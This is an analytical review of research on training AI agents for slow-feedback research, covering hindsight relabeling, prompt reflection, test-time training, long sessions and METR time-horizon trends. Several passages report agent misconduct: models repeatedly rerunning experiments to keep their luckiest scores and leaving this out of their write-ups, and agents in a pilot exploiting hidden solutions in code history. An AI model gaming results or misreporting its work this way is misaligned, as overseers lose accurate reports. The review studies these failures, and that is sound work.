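Dwarkesh Patel argues that people learn from much more than whether they succeeded. An entrepreneur whose first company fails may learn that customers won't pay for the product, or that the company hired a sales team too early. Hardly any of this comes from the failure itself, which provides at most one bit of information. A researcher might likewise finish a failed project knowing that a dataset has bad labels and that the effect, if it exists, is too small to matter. An agent that learned this way would need far fewer projects, so the wait for each result would matter less.

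### Learning on the job

Companies buy practice environments to train agents in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this advance training is pointless if agents will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, Patel says, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.

One of his examples comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But a new colleague would learn the job from a few corrections, while it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides and then another for the next small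 task.

Some people answer that companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make agents learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. Others say it is more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of an agent learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on many skills specific to one company.

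The best reply to Patel is that agents have kept improving without this ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code, and that users of its coding agent seldom complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. He thinks broad training, plus what a model learns from the text in its context, "may just be enough". A million tokens of context can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read.

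Patel objected that coding is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that this supports his own view, since by reading the code the model learns what might take a new employee six months. In his essay, Patel estimated that human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away, while Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one or two.

Neither Patel nor Ryan Greenblatt had changed his position by August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) still expected learning from real work to upend how companies train and sell AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, Greenblatt argued that agents' taste and intuition about experiments were already improving under current methods.

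Amodei's evidence comes mostly from coding, where tests give results quickly and most of what an agent needs to know is already in the files. Research can resemble coding if a laboratory keeps complete records of its failures, since an agent can't read about experiments that nobody wrote down.

### Relabeling failures

Hindsight relabeling treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for completing its task. If the arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the algorithm can relabel that place as the target, which makes the attempt a correct example of how to push a block there.

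Suppose a research agent has to find a change that cuts a model's training time by 20%. It tests three changes five times each. One cuts the time by 7%, and the other two make no measurable difference, so the reward is zero. Relabeling replaces the original task with a new one: "Find out which of these three changes shortens training, and by how much." The unchanged record of the episode is then a good example of how to do the new task.

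The choice of new task matters. If the agent had tried 20 useless changes once each, one of them could easily have looked good by luck. Relabeling that record as "show that this change shortens training" would teach the agent to present luck as a finding.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabeling to language models that use websites and software tools. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit. It fails the task, but its comparison is complete and correct. The method first discards attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations, and lists what the remaining attempts achieved. One model then writes a task that each attempt fulfills, and a different model must confirm the match before the task and attempt are added to the training data.

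Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at web tasks, and 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful attempts at tool-use tasks. Adding relabeled failures to the training data raised success rates on new tasks by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over imitating the successes alone. Training on failures without relabeling them did far worse. Processing the 3,000 web failures took about 26 minutes and cost $2.98. People judged 97.1% of the resulting web examples to be correctly labeled.

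The agents in this experiment learned by imitation. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses relabeling during reinforcement learning for robots. It trains a robot on the tasks the robot happened to accomplish in its failed attempts, so that progress on those tasks helps it learn the one it can't yet do.

Relabeling could save time in slow research because the new task depends only on what has already been recorded. A laboratory could train an agent on a small, careful experiment today, even if it won't know for two years whether the finding matters. The agent would learn how to run such experiments, but not how to judge which ones are worth three months.

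### Turning a record into instructions

A language model can also read the record of an episode and write down what to do next time. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses a failed attempt to produce notes on what went wrong, and also relabels the same behavior as a success at another task to produce notes on what to do.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) uses reflection to improve an agent's prompt without changing the model's weights. The method runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the full records of those runs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. A language model reads these and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, the method adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. It then chooses the next prompt to improve from those that do best on at least one task, which stops the search from getting stuck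 on a single approach.

The resulting instructions can be very specific. One prompt for questions that need several documents includes guidance on writing the second search. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

The table compares this method with GRPO on a model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark.

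| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, multi-document questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

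Most of these attempts were used to compare finished prompts, and the model learned from the records of only 79 to 737 attempts per benchmark. Learning from so few attempts suggests that much of what an agent needs to learn from an attempt is easy to put into words. However, the AIME result suggests that some skills may still require changing the weights.

Written lessons have another advantage when feedback is slow, because they can remain useful after the model that produced them has been replaced. Prompts developed on the 8-billion-weight model raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, from 53.0 to 62.0. A laboratory could therefore give its newest agent lessons from a two-year-old project, even though an ordinary training update from that project would be badly out of date.

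Testing each new prompt is the weak point. After one failed project, a model can easily invent a convincing but wrong explanation. Agrawal and colleagues guard against this by trying the rewritten prompt immediately and keeping it only if the score rises. With three-month projects, the same check would take at least three months per rewrite.

### Training on a single problem

A third method updates the model's weights while it works on one problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called TTT-Discover. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts at the problem and learns from their scores, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run costs about $500. The aim is a single excellent solution, so the trained model doesn't need to be useful for anything else.

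Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is a poor fit for this aim. TTT-Discover instead gives attempt i an advantage of

A_i = e^(βR_i) / mean(e^(βR)) − 1

where R_i is its score and β controls how strongly training favors the best attempts. (The full formula also has a penalty for moving too far from the original model.) Suppose four attempts score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. Subtracting the average gives −0.2, −0.1, 0 and +0.3. With β = 5, the formula gives −0.77, −0.62, −0.38 and +1.78, so only the best attempt becomes more likely.

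The model also starts most attempts from an earlier solution, usually a good one, instead of from scratch. The researchers tested both ideas on a contest to write a fast program for an H100 chip. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favors the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
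| Raises the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favors the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Most of the improvement comes from building on earlier solutions. Ordinary training adds little to that, but training that favors the best attempts takes the result past the human record. Favoring the best attempts may fix the problem Si and colleagues had, when training improved an agent's average research idea but not its best one.

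TTT-Discover also set records on two maths problems, an algorithm contest and a benchmark for removing noise from measurements of gene activity. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal method cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight.

Every attempt got its score quickly. The code had at most ten minutes to run on the maths problems, 400 seconds on the gene data and two seconds in the algorithm contest. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that extending it to rare or pass-or-fail rewards, or to work that a program can't check, is the most important next step. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the computation needed for learning by training only a small model, which suggests changes that a larger model carries out, but it still runs a program to score every candidate.

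### Training without resets

The methods described so far improve an agent by processing its attempts from outside. An agent that learns on the job also has to use its own experience from earlier tasks in later ones. Standard training gives it no practice at this because every task begins with an empty history.

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents complete up to 40 tasks in one session, keeping their conversation and files between tasks. The agents worked faster but carried mistakes forward. One wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking for more. Scripts with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had fetched everything.

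On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in long sessions as on separate tasks, which supports Amodei's view of how much a model can learn from context. But when their context grew from 200,000 tokens to a million, their success rates fell 7.1 and 4.3 points below their scores on separate tasks, which suggests they didn't use the extra context well.

The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model inside such sessions. Each training example starts with a saved history of about 100,000 tokens, including failed tasks. The model then works through the next six tasks in order, eight separate times. The reward for each task except the last is 85% its own score and 15% the average score on the tasks after it. If the model scores 1.0 on the first task and averages 0.4 on the other five, the first task's reward is 0.91. An average of 0.8 on the later tasks would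 raise it to 0.97.

Average training reward rose by only 3% on separate tasks, from 0.537 to 0.555, but by 91% on the same tasks inside long sessions, from 0.232 to 0.443. The long sessions gave a much stronger training signal. However, their final reward was still below the starting reward on separate tasks, so much of what the model learned was how to cope with a long history.

Training used only personal-assistant tasks, such as managing email and calendars. The table shows the percentage of software tasks solved, a measure of how well the skill carried over.

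| Training | Separate tasks | One long session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Separate tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Separate tasks, each after a saved history | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved history | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks in a row after a saved history | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Practice with a long history accounted for nearly all the gain in accuracy. Adding sequences of tasks mainly made the agent more efficient, cutting output tokens by 21% to 41%. Rewarding the agent for how its work on one task affected later tasks helped only slightly.

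These results complicate Patel's claim that learning on the job would make advance training pointless, since advance training made this agent better at working with its own experience. They are weaker evidence that agents can learn from failure as people do, because the tasks were independent and an agent could do well by ignoring most of what came before. But in a separate test where later tasks depended on earlier ones, the trained agent's success rate on physics problems rose from 35% to 55%.

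Agents can also learn the wrong things as they work. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents discovered that the hidden history of the code contained the official solutions. By the third task they were solving every task. No agent did this when the tasks were run separately, because each reset erased the discovery.

### Physical experiments as the reward

Agents can also get richer feedback from physical measurements made in laboratories. Agarwal, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the company Periodic Labs does this in materials science. Robots make a material, and an instrument records how it scatters X-rays. A language model has to identify the material's crystal structures from the resulting pattern, and a physics-based calculation checks whether its answer explains the measurement.

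At the start of training, the best of several answers was right about 63% of the time. Training raised the model's average accuracy to that level and improved its best answers too. Agarwal says the curves look much like those from training on maths and code, although this training used noisy data from real instruments.

Agarwal chose to train the agent on analyzing results, partly because that is easier to check than the choice of hypotheses. The agent interprets a measurement that the laboratory has already made, so it gets its reward without waiting for a new material. The training results show that physical data can provide a useful reward, but they show little about how training would go if every attempt included a new experiment.

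A laboratory's capacity could matter as much as the length of each experiment. A robotic laboratory that made 100 materials a day would need 527 days to produce 52,700 results, one for each episode in Faraday's training. Overlapping the batches would not shorten this time, because the robots would already be working at full capacity.

### How many attempts these methods still need

A method that learns more from each attempt may still need many attempts. The table shows how long collecting the attempts in these experiments would take if each attempt were a three-month project and a laboratory ran 80 at a time.

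| Experiment | Attempts | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight relabeling on web tasks | 3,500 | 11 years |
| Written reflection, average per benchmark | 3,936 | 12 years |
| Weight updates on one problem | 25,600 | 80 years |
| Training without resets | about 230,000 | 720 years |

Relabeling looks better than this if a laboratory already has records of failed projects to use. Written reflection also looks better if we count only the attempts that the model learned from. Even then, a laboratory running 80 three-month projects at a time would need about two and a half years to finish 737, and it couldn't always run 80 at once because each new prompt builds on the results of earlier ones. That is slow but possible, assuming that reflection works as well on long research projects as on short questions, which these experiments didn't test.

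None of the experiments had to wait months for a score, so the case for these methods in slow research is still largely an extrapolation. The case is most plausible when the work itself takes a long time, because three months of experiments produce plenty of evidence to learn from along the way. It is much weaker when most of the delay is waiting, as with a funding proposal, because the record of the work can't show whether the research will succeed.

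## Does skill from short tasks carry over to long research?

Even the training methods that need the fewest attempts still need hundreds, so companies will probably keep training mostly on tasks that take minutes or hours. Slow feedback is a smaller problem if agents trained on such short tasks can also do research that lasts for weeks, or if newer models are getting closer to doing so.

In a clean test, researchers would train agents only on short tasks, give them longer tasks of the same kind, and wait to see whether their results held up. Nobody has published such a test. Academic researchers know what their small models trained on, but the longest tasks in their experiments are far shorter than a research project. Falck and colleagues came closest with Faraday, which trained on attempts of up to an hour and then tried eight tasks of up to eight hours, too few to support a firm conclusion.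 Tests of the leading models use real research questions, but outsiders don't know what those models trained on.

Many of these tests also measure a task by the hours it would take a skilled person. An agent may finish a person's week of programming in an afternoon, but it can't make a three-week experiment finish sooner. Progress on this measure therefore shows that agents can handle more work in one go, but it shows little about how they handle long experiments and nothing about how they handle results that arrive late.

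### From four steps to sixteen

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps in a task and kept almost everything else the same. Their agent transforms a table through a series of operations, such as sorting the rows or selecting columns. At each step it sees two commands, written out in full, and must pick the one that can run next. A program checks every intermediate table.

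A model with 1.7 billion weights was trained to imitate 800 correct actions from four-step tasks, without reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 20 new tasks the model solved.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-step tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks of the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |

After the fourth step of the 16-step tasks, the model trained on four-step tasks chose the right command 50.4% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. It finished none of the 16-step tasks, while an agent choosing at random would finish about 57% of them, because the agent could issue up to 32 commands per task and a wrong one only used up a turn. The trained model probably failed because it kept repeating wrong commands instead of trying the other option. Its training examples contained only correct actions, so it had never seen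 a command fail. Reinforcement learning would have let it make mistakes and try again, and might have taught it a skill that carried over better.

The model's main difficulty was finding the relevant information. By default, the agent saw the contents of every table produced so far, so its input grew with each step. When Nie and colleagues showed it only the data needed for the next action, the same model solved all 20 of the eight-step tasks and 18 of the tasks with 16 steps. It had evidently learned how to choose a command, but only when it saw no irrelevant data. A real research agent can't get this kind of help, because whoever selected the data would already have to know the right next action.

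Training models on only the relevant data didn't prepare them for the full view either. In three separate runs, models trained this way on 16-step tasks solved all 50 test tasks when shown only the relevant data, but none when shown the full view. This may not hold everywhere, because a larger model trained on a shortened view of ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, chose better actions in both the shortened and full views.

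Training at the right length needed only 50 complete 16-step tasks. This is encouraging for slow research, because a large laboratory could finish 50 long projects. However, each of those tasks came with the correct action at every step, which nobody has for new research.

A better general model may also close much of the gap. In the full view, an 8-billion-weight model with no training on these tasks solved 1 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. A 27-billion-weight model, also untrained on them, solved 19 of the eight-step tasks and 16 of the 16-step ones. The larger model came from a newer generation, so its size may not explain the improvement.

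### Longer records and recovery from errors

Training on longer records of work might teach agents to cope with the later stages of a project, when earlier mistakes start to matter. Dang, Just and Jia tested this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), using agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate records of a stronger model's completed tasks, cutting off each record after a fixed number of tokens. They then gave the model eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a test of terminal work.

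| Tokens kept per record | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Successes without that error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |

The longer records seem to have made the agent better in general, with no special benefit for recovery. Dang and colleagues link them to better recovery because successes after an error rose from 61 with the shortest records to 83 with the longest. But other successes also rose, from 17 to 27, and the share of successes that were recoveries fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

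When records grew beyond 12,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts stayed about the same, but each took an average of 12.7 rounds of commands, up from 10.8. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. Their explanation is that the later parts of records differ more from one another, so a model needs more examples to learn from them.

Choosing the long records carefully helped more than lengthening them. The researchers first trained the model on short records, then used only the continuations to which this model assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126 at the 16,000-token limit. With half of the long data, the model still reached 122, and training took 23% less time. A laboratory with only a few dozen long projects might therefore do well to select the records to which its agent already assigns high probability.

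These experiments agree with the earlier ones on chained maths problems, where practice on single problems hardly helped with chains of five. Small models need at least some practice on longer tasks. But 16,000 tokens is about an eighth of the length of the software-engineering episodes that Zhang's survey describes, and the leading models have trained on far more varied work. The experiments show that skill can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens in the agents that companies use for research.

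### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave leading agents a whole research project. Each agent had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models had seen the SDPO paper, and they had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, enough to run eight chips for about 16 days.

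OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to improve on the starting method, apparently by copying techniques it already knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 developed a method that did not improve performance.

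Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. Their records show that both recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Habits from short tasks may have contributed to this. Practice tasks often reward an agent's best score, so an agent that keeps its luckiest run will do well. In a research project, the same habit produces a false finding. This is only one possible explanation, and Owen and Bye don't know whether the models were cheating, confused or inconsistent.

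The test is informative about carry-over because the agents could measure each method as soon as its training run finished, and they still made little progress. Newer models probably knew the paper from their training data but also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short of the original even when Epoch gave it the full paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one, which counts against the view that they lack only research taste.

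But Epoch set a high bar by comparing the agents with a published success. Most people who set out to invent a training method probably don't produce one as good as SDPO. The comparison also covers only one method, which is a small sample. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Testing agents on unpublished research avoids the problem that they may already know the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers then judged the results.

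The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they couldn't make substantial progress on either question, and the original researchers rejected both papers. This is the clearest published case of agents that can do each technical task in a project but can't produce a good answer from that work. It also resembles the work that is hard to train agents for when feedback is slow, since an expert had to judge the result.

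Two projects are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. Even if agents satisfied the original researchers half the time, they would fail both projects a quarter of the time. The judges had also spent months on their own answers and may have been slow to appreciate a different one. But they knew the questions better than any other reviewer could, so they were probably hard to fool with work that only looked good.

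*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about this study, contrasts it with the many evaluations that found agents making progress over the previous year. Those evaluations used narrow tasks where success is easy to check. If companies train on similar tasks, good scores show how well the training works but not whether the skill carries over to a project with no clear measure of success.

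### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on how often its agents finish tasks its researchers delegate to them. The rates below cover tasks the agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

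Agents still did worse on longer tasks, but the difference shrank. The success rate on longer tasks was 57% of the rate on shorter ones in March and 76% in October.

Success also fell more slowly with task length than it would if every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure. With that constant risk, if the shorter tasks took three hours and the longer ones six, an agent that finished 46% of the shorter tasks would finish 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. Agents may be catching some of their own mistakes, or researchers may be delegating long tasks only when they look manageable.

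A three-week project takes a person about 120 hours of full-time work. If each doubling of length reduced success by the same proportion as the step from three hours to six, agents would have finished about 1% of such projects in March and 11% in October. Two data points are too few for a reliable extrapolation to 120 hours, but if the pattern held, a modest gain on short tasks could become a large relative gain on long ones.

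The agents may not have improved as much as it appears. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers may have learned what to delegate. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks would separate these explanations, but the results would be less representative of everyday work.

The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Watching a training run can take days, but each decision is brief. An agent might therefore handle a long experiment well by doing a series of short checks well, as supporters of short tasks hope.

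In September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This is consistent with the October figures if agents finish some multi-day tasks but fail most.

### Benchmark trends and everyday work

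The best-known measure of task length is METR's, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's original chart, this length doubled about every seven months. If the trend applied to research, agents would soon manage projects of several weeks, even if they hadn't been trained on projects that long.

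The growth rate of AI time horizons seems reliable for the tasks METR used. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It also remains untested whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time could be different.

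It is much less clear that the trend describes ordinary research work. Naam (2026) compares it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length that agents can complete 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times Google's. Benchmark scores for the best models in September 2026 suggest a length of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would be about 12 minutes.

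Agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours can still need tasks as short as 12 minutes to succeed 80% of the time, if their success rate rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. Some failures may have nothing to do with length. A researcher can delegate a task that turns out to be impossible, while a benchmark usually includes only tasks that somebody knows how to do. Naam includes this difference among the criticisms of the comparison.

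Part of the difference may come from what companies train on. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of METR's tasks in one important range of lengths were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which OpenAI had openly targeted when training its coding agents. That range had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could considerably raise the estimated length of the tasks a model can complete.

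METR has suggested that training on similar tasks may also help explain why agents did better on MirrorCode, another test of long programming work, than on METR's own tasks. The other reason it gave was that MirrorCode tasks come with a precise specification that a program can check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade each of METR's tasks and look for the properties that make them easy for agents. The pattern was hard to explain with simple, measurable properties. Because METR built its tasks so that it could score them, they show little about how agents do when nobody can score the result quickly.

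### Tasks that need research judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the update. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

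In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is particularly relevant here because an evaluation's value depends on what researchers later learn by using it. METR's researchers had to predict that value, so they might have been wrong about a few designs, but they are less likely to have been wrong about all of them.

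In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about low-quality output. Their accounts suggest improvement, though. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. Patel expected short tasks to miss large-scale ideas like these. A few recollections can't show how much the agent contributed, or whether it would have recognized the best idea without a researcher's help.

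Anthropic's figures show agents taking on a larger share of research, but not who supplies the judgment. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this figure.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. People and agents produced that gain together. It is good evidence that agents are useful to a laboratory, but being useful is easier than running a long project alone.

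### Ten measurable failures

The best recent evidence in favor of short tasks comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

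This is real research, and it supports Greenblatt's argument that a laboratory can turn much of AI research into problems with a score. But somebody had already identified the ten failures and worked out how to measure them, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth studying. The scores also don't show whether the improvements would matter in larger models.

Epoch's agents also had a score to improve, and they did badly. One likely reason is that they could run fewer trials. Experiments on small models usually take little compute, so an agent can try many methods and keep the ones that work. An agent with 3,000 chip-hours for training a larger model has to choose its experiments more carefully. The comparisons also differed, because SDPO was a finished method that had already succeeded, while the 28 researchers contributed ideas. If the number of trials is the main reason, short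 tasks teach agents to search quickly through many options, a skill that becomes less useful as each experiment takes longer.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that AI can do long and difficult work. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

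These results rule out some strongly pessimistic views, such as the view that models can only repeat short, familiar steps. If companies trained their models mostly on maths problems with quick answers, the results are also an impressive example of skill carrying over to much longer problems.

Even long projects in mathematics don't test the effect of delayed feedback, because a mathematician or a computer can check a proof as soon as it is finished. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a long time to produce and runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

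Mistakes in mathematics can also be found quickly. The day after OpenAI released its results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A comparable error in a three-month experiment might go unnoticed until another laboratory tried to repeat the result.

Lean also gives feedback during the work. An agent that splits a proof into a thousand smaller claims can check each one before relying on it, so a long proof becomes a series of short tasks with dependable grades. Most experimental projects don't divide this way. An agent can check that its code runs and its data are clean, but it can't check whether its hypothesis is right until the experiment is over.

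Another advantage of famous conjectures is that mathematicians had already spent decades, or more than a century, establishing that they were worth solving. Proving one shows great skill at answering a question somebody else chose, but it doesn't show whether the same model could choose a good question whose value would take years to appear.

### What companies train on

These results are hard to interpret because companies don't publish their training data. When an agent gets better at eight-hour tasks, the skill may have carried over from shorter ones, or the company may have started training on eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's October figures fit both explanations, and so do the proofs, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have trained their models on long proofs as well as short problems.

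Failures are somewhat easier to interpret. The leading models had already trained extensively on coding and other quickly graded work when Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested them. Their poor results are therefore decent evidence that this training had not been enough for open-ended projects by mid-2026. The results don't show that more of the same training would fail, and they provide little evidence about whether a small amount of practice on long projects would fix the problem.

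The failures also go out of date quickly. Companies have released several stronger models since these tests. The tests are hard to repeat because once a model has learned about SDPO from its training data, Epoch needs a new, unpublished method to test it fairly.

Access to a company's internal evidence helps only if the evaluator can publish it. METR saw confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

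A company could run a much better test itself by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one only on tasks of up to an hour and the other on a mix that included tasks lasting days. Each copy would then attempt three-week projects, and experts who didn't know which copy had done the work would judge the results. If one copy succeeded 30% of the time and the other 40%, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 180 projects per copy. With 80 projects running at a time, the attempts would take about 15 weeks. The experts' grades would show whether practice on longer tasks improves the work, but finding out which results held up would take as long as it does now.

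## Can anyone tell early which research will hold up?

Critics, rubric judges and expert reviewers can replace a delayed result only if they can recognize good research before anyone knows how it turned out. Training an agent against a grader tends to make the grader less accurate, so the fairest test uses graders that no agent has trained against. If even those graders do badly, early grades are a weak basis for training.

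So far, experts have done little better than chance at several kinds of prediction, while models that learned from thousands of past results have done clearly better. But most of these studies tested predictions of benchmark scores or citations, and none followed findings for years to see whether they held up.

### Experts' opinions of safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

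In their first scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 65% among the experts who ranked Faraday's attempts. Agreement rose to 68% for scores that strongly confident researchers gave after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the test from the 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. That figure covers only pairs that at least one expert found clear, and a trainer would also have to grade the unclear ones.

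Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. This is weak evidence of judgment, because the standard error for random guessing on 92 pairs is 5.2 points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. The other 18 models scored as low as about 41%, and all were within two standard errors of chance.

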